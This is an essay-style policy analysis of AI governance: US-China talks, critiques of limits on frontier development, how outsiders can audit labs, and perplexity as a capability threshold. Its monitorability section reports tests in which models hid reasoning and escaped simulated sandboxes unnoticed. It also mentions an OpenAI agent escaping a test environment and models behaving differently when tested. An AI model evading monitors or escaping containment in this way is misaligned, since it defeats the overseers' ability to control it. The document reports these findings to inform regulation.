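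Each step in this order is useful even if the next never comes, but the order leaves the Chinese state institute until near the end. In the meantime, China would face an American-led bloc that pooled its money and kept the best chips for its members. Belfield argues that a joint allied project would be less adversarial than a national one. Beijing might still treat it as the other side racing, and in that case the best response in the table is to race too. The partnership would also be a state-backed developer itself, and would need outside inspection as much as any rival's program.

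Events since 2024 have made the plan harder to carry out. Belfield counted on federal reporting requirements under President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, whatever safety rules China adopts. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can buy under license is NVIDIA's second-tier H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees few orders for it because China is trying to develop its own chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". As long as that is true, an offer of better chips in return for inspections could be attractive, but Washington would have to reverse its current policy to make it.

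### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' newsletter analysis, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, finds no concrete cooperation in what the two sides published afterwards. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without another official round.

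Trump and President Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry said on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders only discussed limits. Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", as quoted in Salvador's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (2026).

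The two governments put more in writing after Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its AI passage beside the Chinese one. The two passages are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due by or in November, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

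Neither commitment limits what a country may build or lets the other country inspect it. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel, which the press likened to the Cold War hotline. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

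A working channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, for instance if an escaped AI agent attacked the other country's networks and the attack looked like a military operation. It would do little to assure each country about the other's conduct, because it carries only what governments choose to report, and a government that was secretly racing would not disclose it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize follow-up.

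Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

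The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI is the closest the United States and China have come to a rule on their own conduct as states. But it covers how armed forces use AI, not what anyone may train, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

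### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain would use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the country as an honest broker. On November 30 Burnham put human control of AI at the center of the presidency. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

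Britain is giving the proposed compact priority over dedicated AI legislation of its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common international safeguards first, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. If the talks fail, Britain could have neither an international agreement nor a dedicated AI law.

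*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Enikos that draws on reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" facing American reservations, disagreements at home and a very tight timetable. Such a coalition might agree on common tests and reporting rules that could later serve as the basis for a wider agreement. It would not solve the problem in the payoff table if the United States or China, the two states most able to race, stayed out.

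### Whether rivals would sign

One objection is that rivals will refuse to sign, or will sign and cheat. Recent statements support the first concern, since Beijing has rejected pacing AI development and Trump has rejected regulating it globally.

Supporters reply that enemies have made such agreements before. Teng, an expert quoted in China Daily, points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and calls cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. Washington and Moscow did not need to trust each other, because START let each send inspectors to the other's bases. Some of Trump's supporters accept this reasoning. Salvador, a fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, wants agreements with China on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and on acceptable use, and argues that technical verification can replace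 "blind trust".

These replies show that hostility alone need not prevent an agreement. But Teng's examples are crisis communication, safety testing and defense against criminals and terrorists, where both governments gain and neither gives up a lead. Rivals' willingness to cooperate on these matters is only weak evidence that they would accept a cap on their most valuable models. Salvador also worries about burdens on American companies.

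START is the better precedent for a cap, but the stakes were different. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have won a war by hiding a few missiles. If a few months of secret training could produce a decisive lead in AI, the gain from cheating would be far greater, and by the earlier arithmetic detection would have to be much more reliable. Reliable detection may also be harder, because chips, unlike missiles, can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. Singer describes the science of verifying AI commitments as nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

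Belfield's comparison with nuclear energy is based on the idea that frontier training needs huge, visible data centers and a steady supply of scarce chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread across many sites removed that need. The nuclear regime took decades to build, and Belfield expects the AI institutions to take years or decades, but Amodei's September warning about AI agents concerned the following 6 to 12 months.

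## The case against legal limits on frontier development

Critics oppose both national and international legal limits on building more capable AI, but they mostly accept rules on how people use it. Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues for this view at length in a June 2026 working paper. The Trump administration also opposes international limits, partly for different reasons.

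### Rules on use and rules on development

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, distinguishes rules on the use of AI from rules on its development, both of which people often call "regulating AI". Rules on use govern, for example, how a hospital uses AI to diagnose patients or how a bank uses it to decide on loans. Koonin considers these rules workable, and many are already in force.

Rules on development govern the research and large training runs that produce the next generation of models. By Koonin's count, dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions do this work, using published methods and chips that anyone can buy or rent, so no government can decide alone which capabilities will exist. Koonin objects to measures meant to stop or slow development, such as official approval before release or a treaty that caps training, but not to making developers disclose what they know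 about their models.

### Three obstacles to limiting development

The argument that limits would be hard to verify assumes that building AI leaves no physical trace outsiders could recognize. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites and air sampling can detect. Biological weapons are easier to hide, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a country might reveal its plans by vaccinating its own people before an attack. Koonin ranks AI as harder to detect than either. From outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented servers would look like running a weather forecast. If the assumption is right, nobody could police a treaty that capped development. Domestic oversight could still be useful, as Koonin acknowledges.

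But that example is well below the frontier. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Even this run would occupy about 1,900 chips of the 2023 generation for a little over three months, and a run at the threshold would need 30,000 to finish in the same time. Koonin's claim that a bedroom can now be a laboratory is plausible for someone altering an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but not for someone training a frontier model from scratch. The premise will become more accurate if better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer chips.

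Koonin argues that self-interest is an obstacle to a treaty, because states keep agreements when they lose little by complying and break them when they would lose more. He cites the climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris, after which some countries withdrew, quietly revised their targets or went on increasing their emissions. AI would tempt states more, because a lead brings military power as well as economic growth. Koonin concludes that a treaty would erode. While it lasted, it would hold back democracies, whose compliance others can observe, and leave authoritarian states free to cheat.

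Supporters of a treaty accept much of this reasoning, which also underlies the payoff table in the previous section. They reach the opposite conclusion because they think detection can make cheating unprofitable, so self-interest is a decisive obstacle only if verification also fails. Koonin also concedes that nuclear nonproliferation slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it, and Amodei's pacing is meant only to slow frontier development.

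The third obstacle is political. AI already helps people discover drugs, forecast the weather and write software, so limits would meet opposition from oncologists, farmers and teachers as well as from AI companies. Koonin concludes that no administration could sustain limits on development indefinitely. This conclusion concerns how long limits would last and doesn't show that they would do harm. The objection is also weaker against short delays, since a hospital could keep using existing models while a developer waited 60 days to use a new one for research.

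Koonin recognizes that many Americans are hostile to AI, but thinks they overwhelmingly object to its uses and energy needs, not to American leadership in developing it. Since June, opposition to the pace of development has become more prominent. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for pacing development, and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) described AI as a political liability for the president.

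### The administration's objection to global rules

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said there (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He thinks that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralized control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. This objection would stand even if inspectors could check every data center. He dismissed international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

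Treaty supporters could reply that states sometimes accept such a sacrifice to get a rival to make the same one, as the United States did when it admitted Soviet inspectors to its missile bases.

Kratsios also argued that focusing policy on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and isolates developing countries. How much a rule favors incumbents depends partly on how legislators write it, and California exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. Kratsios did favor some regulation in the speech. He supported rules for particular uses and sectors, and a national framework that would protect children, workers and intellectual property.

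### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump has been less consistent. On September 13, he warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He reasoned that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He also suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

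ABC News reports that, in the same series of posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was therefore willing to restrain a developer case by case, but not to adopt general rules defining in advance when the government could do so.

The voluntary accord with six companies followed on September 29. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super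 Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

Trump sounded more open to rules after Republicans lost both houses of Congress on November 3. "I don't mind guardrails," he said in an interview that CBS broadcast five days later, adding that he was open to working on them with Democrats. But Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. His condition was that rules must not leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China, which he described as free of such limits, although China does regulate AI services offered to its public.

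On November 19, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) and Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, then quote him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". "Globalist" would repeat Kratsios's position and leave room for a strong American law, while "robust" would rule out most of what Amodei and ARI want. All three reports also quote Trump as opposing "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which favors the reading that he opposes strong regulation in general. Prokerala notes that the pool's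 excerpts named no specific rule or bill.

The administration imposes binding controls on chips. According to Business Standard, the Commerce Department's November rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would require data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American license for advanced chips. The administration therefore accepts licensing when it restrains a rival, but Order 14409 rules it out for American models.

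### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics often treat three separate claims as one: that nobody can verify compliance with limits on development, that the limits restrain only developers who obey the law, and that they do more harm than good. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false.

An experiment could test the claim that limits on frontier development cannot be verified. One team would hide a frontier-scale training run among ordinary computing work, and another would look for it with only the access a treaty might realistically allow. If the inspectors usually found the run, that would count against the claim. The claim would become much stronger if a developer reached frontier capabilities with a few hundred chips.

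Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. Suppose each monthly check has a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret program. If the checks are independent, the chance of exposure within six months is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74 percent. In the first payoff table, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection passed one third. The 74 percent figure is too high if inspectors do not know that a site exists, because they would then miss it every month for the same reason. But Koonin accepts the general point about nuclear inspections, calling the system "not nothing" even though Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time.

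The claim that limits bind only the law-abiding applies within countries as well as between them. Koonin sees some merit in supervising AI developers the way examiners supervise banks, but points out that a bank cannot easily leave because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models.

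This claim would be weaker if developers under strict rules stayed and complied, or if Chinese progress slowed when American progress did, as the AI Futures Project predicts. Supporters of limits can also reply that the developers within reach of the law matter most. Koonin refers to thousands of actors building capable systems, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs, and new dangers are likely to appear first in those labs' models.

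The Commerce Department's chip rule also tests Koonin's view of computing power as a commodity that anyone can buy. The administration assumes it can deny that power to Chinese companies, even in other countries' data centers. If the rule works, frontier developers depend on a supply that governments can cut off, much as banks depend on the central bank. The case against limits is stronger if Chinese companies get around the rule through other countries, as Koonin says states have done with earlier export controls.

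Whether limits cost more than they save depends on quantities that the critics do not estimate. Suppose a limit costs *C* dollars a year, a catastrophe would do *L* dollars of damage, and the limit lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by *d*. The limit is worth having if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If *L* is $500 billion and *C* is $5 billion, the limit is worth having if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. If *C* is $50 billion, it must lower the probability by more than ten percentage points.

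Trump's "hoax" post in effect sets *d* at zero, which would mean that no limit is worth any cost. He later admitted that AI has bad elements, which makes that position harder to hold, so the argument has to rest on a high cost, *C*. For both Trump and Koonin, the largest cost is that China might take the lead, which is hard to express in dollars. Evidence that safety rules cost little and left the American lead intact would count against the argument, as would a serious accident that a limit would have prevented.

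Critics could say that rules on use would prevent most of the harm at lower cost, but those rules miss harm that happens inside a laboratory before release, when there is no customer or product to regulate. A thief could copy a model's weights, or the model could attack outside systems during a test. OpenAI's pause in September came after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and no rule on hiring, lending or medical diagnosis would have applied to that escape.

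### What the critics would do instead

The administration's alternative is mostly to spread American technology. Kratsios announced new financing to help developing countries buy American AI systems, a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help deploy them, and an initiative for industry-led standards on AI agents. The standards could make agents more secure, but the administration leaves dangerous frontier models mainly to voluntary review and self-policing by companies.

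Koonin assumes that dangerous models will exist whatever governments do, and so would spend more on defense. This means protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, learning to detect and counter adversaries' systems, and securing model weights. Koonin also wants public money for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave. Progress there could make oversight easier, so Koonin does not regard the whole verification problem as permanent.

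Koonin would seek narrow international agreements on technologies with severe harms and limited benefits. The candidates are autonomous weapons that no human really controls, the use of AI to design biological or chemical agents, and AI attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. The November agreement between Trump and Xi on military decisions is a step toward an agreement on autonomous weapons.

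Such agreements are modeled on the screening of DNA orders, which works because a company can check an order without knowing who designed the sequence or how. An agreement against AI systems that design pathogens would be harder to police because, by Koonin's own argument, outsiders cannot tell a dangerous model in training from a harmless one.

At home, Koonin would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence. Officials would stay in continuous contact with developers and could require them to fix problems before they became public crises. This goes further than California's law, which does not provide for an inspector. Koonin rejects approval before release because it implies that officials can stop a model, but does not explain what they could do if a developer refused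 to make a fix. The proposal would come close to Amodei's if officials could hold the model back; otherwise it would depend on the developer's cooperation, as OpenAI's plan for evaluations by CAISI does.

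## Can outsiders check what a company is doing?

Most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it, and the company usually decides what to show outsiders. This is a problem for the auditors in the Illinois act, the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants and the inspectors that Koonin would accept. During 2026 outsiders got a closer look inside frontier developers than before, which provides some evidence of what they can find out.

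### What makes a rule checkable

A rule is easy to check if it meets four conditions. It must concern a quantity or event that everyone defines the same way. Complying with it or breaking it must leave a record that is hard to falsify. The checker must have access to that record. Two competent checkers working separately must be able to reach the same verdict.

The table applies these conditions to four sample rules, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

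| Rule | Is the quantity defined? | What is the record? | What access does a checker need? | Would two checkers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | A public document | A web browser | Yes, on whether it exists |
| Test each model before using it internally | Mostly, once the rule defines "test" and "use" | Dated company logs | Logs and test results | On whether the test came first, less on whether it was thorough |
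| Report serious incidents | Partly, since someone must judge what is serious | Company logs, which may miss the incident | Logs, monitoring systems and staff | On clear cases only |
| Do not exceed a capability limit | Not yet, because developers have no agreed measure | The model itself | Every advanced model, including unreleased ones | Only with a common test |

The capability limit comes last because nobody has agreed how to measure it. With an agreed measure, it could move up to second place, since a checker could test the model directly instead of trusting anyone's notes. Incident reporting has less room to improve because a checker must show that no incidents are missing from a company's reports.

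A checkable rule also needs somebody able to check it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems that worked had clear requirements, verification, a capable institution and means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. For the riskiest AI developers, the study sketches a government regime that combines several methods, each of which misses things that another might catch: audits, in-person inspections, incident reports, quarterly risk reports, attempted break-ins by government testers and whistleblower protection.

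### Document audits

An auditor can read a company's framework, risk reports and records and check whether they support the company's conclusions. This takes few resources and can expose bad reasoning. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much information about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

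METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because METR had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. An auditor with only the report would have known that the argument was weak, but not whether the model was dangerous.

Auditors also have trouble noticing what a document leaves out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but someone who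 read only that sentence would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its research speed than its own staff believed.

### Testing before release

A tester with access to the model can check some claims directly. If the tester gets the model to break into a network, the model can do it, whatever the company has reported. A failed attempt proves much less, because a tester with more skill or more time might have succeeded.

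Rare behavior is particularly hard to rule out. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 100 test runs, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 percent, which would still allow 30,000 attempts in a million tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 runs without an attempt. Even then, the result holds only if the model behaves the same way in real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

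A test before public release comes too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use, and it covers only one version of a model that the company may keep changing.

### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

Embedded evaluators would address the timing problem by staying inside the company. Amodei says they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

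In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps resident examiners at the largest national banks. They are public officials with a legal right to see a bank's records. An AI evaluator invited by a company has neither that status nor that right. The company can narrow the work, edit what the evaluator publishes or decline to renew the arrangement. The legal requirement that Amodei wants could stop companies from declining to renew. Whether they could still narrow the work or edit the findings would depend on the law's provisions for access and publication.

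Bank supervision also shows that access is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators who spend years working with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, or hope to work there.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees can reveal what a company hides from its auditors, and California's act protects those in safety roles who do. A report is more likely when many people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64 percent if 20 people know (1 − 0.95^20), but about 14 percent if only three do. In practice, the same threat or loyalty can keep a whole team silent, so the chances are not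 independent. Companies are also handing more of their research to AI agents, so fewer people may see any given violation.

A company can only report the incidents it notices. One that had ten incidents and detected 30 percent of them would report three, and would look better than one that had four and detected them all. A regulator therefore cannot interpret the number of reports without knowing how good the company's monitoring is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's October review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

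### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a trial of embedded evaluation. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for any rule against full recursive self-improvement. METR staff worked on it at the company from August 12 to October 29, beginning before Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators in September.

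The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny, the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling the access to internal data unprecedented. The data included measurements from both main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. But METR saw less than an employee working on Anthropic's unreleased models would have. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

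METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

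A rule that applied once research had doubled in speed would be hard to enforce with a measurement like this, because two honest checkers could use the same data and disagree about whether the company had crossed the line. Something similar happened with a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall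 rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since details of faster training methods would help competitors. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment about it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. A regulator entitled to read the full report in confidence could also check the evidence without publishing anything useful to competitors.

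Bot Mutiny also reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have helped a legislator who wanted to require a minimum share for safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticized redactions.

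The assessment is good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot in eleven weeks from a company that wants them there, but it doesn't show much about what they could learn from a company with something to hide. Anthropic chose the arrangement and could end parts of it, and METR was estimating a rate of progress, not looking for violations.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Outsiders who check a company's safeguards depend partly on the company's ability to see what its own models are doing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, calls this monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Companies commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the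 reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned of the problem in May. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives figures from three of the experiments.

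In the first, AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had solved only those that would take such a student about six. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot catch a plan the model can form without writing it down.

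In the second experiment, AISI tested whether models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The results show what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

In the third, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards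 switched off. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, had a rate of 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring valuable despite these results, but they mean that a safeguard can become less effective when the company changes only the model. An auditor who confirmed in January that a company monitored its agents' reasoning could not assume that the monitor still worked on a new model in June. A rule would be safer if it required the company to measure, for every new model, how often its monitor catches planted misbehavior.

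### Perplexity as a capability limit

A capability limit needs a measure. The one that Altman and Brockman suggested in November comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Models predict text one token at a time, and perplexity measures how well they do it. Take a test text of *N* tokens, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

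loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, meaning it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.84. Lower values mean better predictions, so a capability limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value.

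OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent. Because the loss fell by only about 0.23 between a simple chatbot and a model that could solve open problems, a useful limit would have to be accurate to at least the second decimal place.

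Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Developers would not exceed a limit until they understood their models' behavior better and had better ways to monitor it, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. They would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. Like Altman and Brockman, Pachocki does not say what the first limit should be. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code sample is small (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), which makes the second decimal place of its perplexity scores less certain.

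Perplexity has some advantages over the compute thresholds in current law. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same number of operations, which a compute threshold would miss but perplexity would usually register. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing anything down, the same ability that AISI saw growing. A limit on perplexity might therefore also hold back one of the abilities that make models hard to monitor.

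Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it.

One objection is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful answers, a model can become far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan on this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in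 2023 would have allowed most of the progress of the next three years.

Kaplan also thinks that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). On that estimate, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to concentrate on other ways of improving their models.

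Each company measures loss on its own private code, so OpenAI's 0.76 would not mean the same thing as a 0.76 from Anthropic. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so a rule against models with a loss below 0.9 would stop the first and allow the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but only if both companies used the same text.

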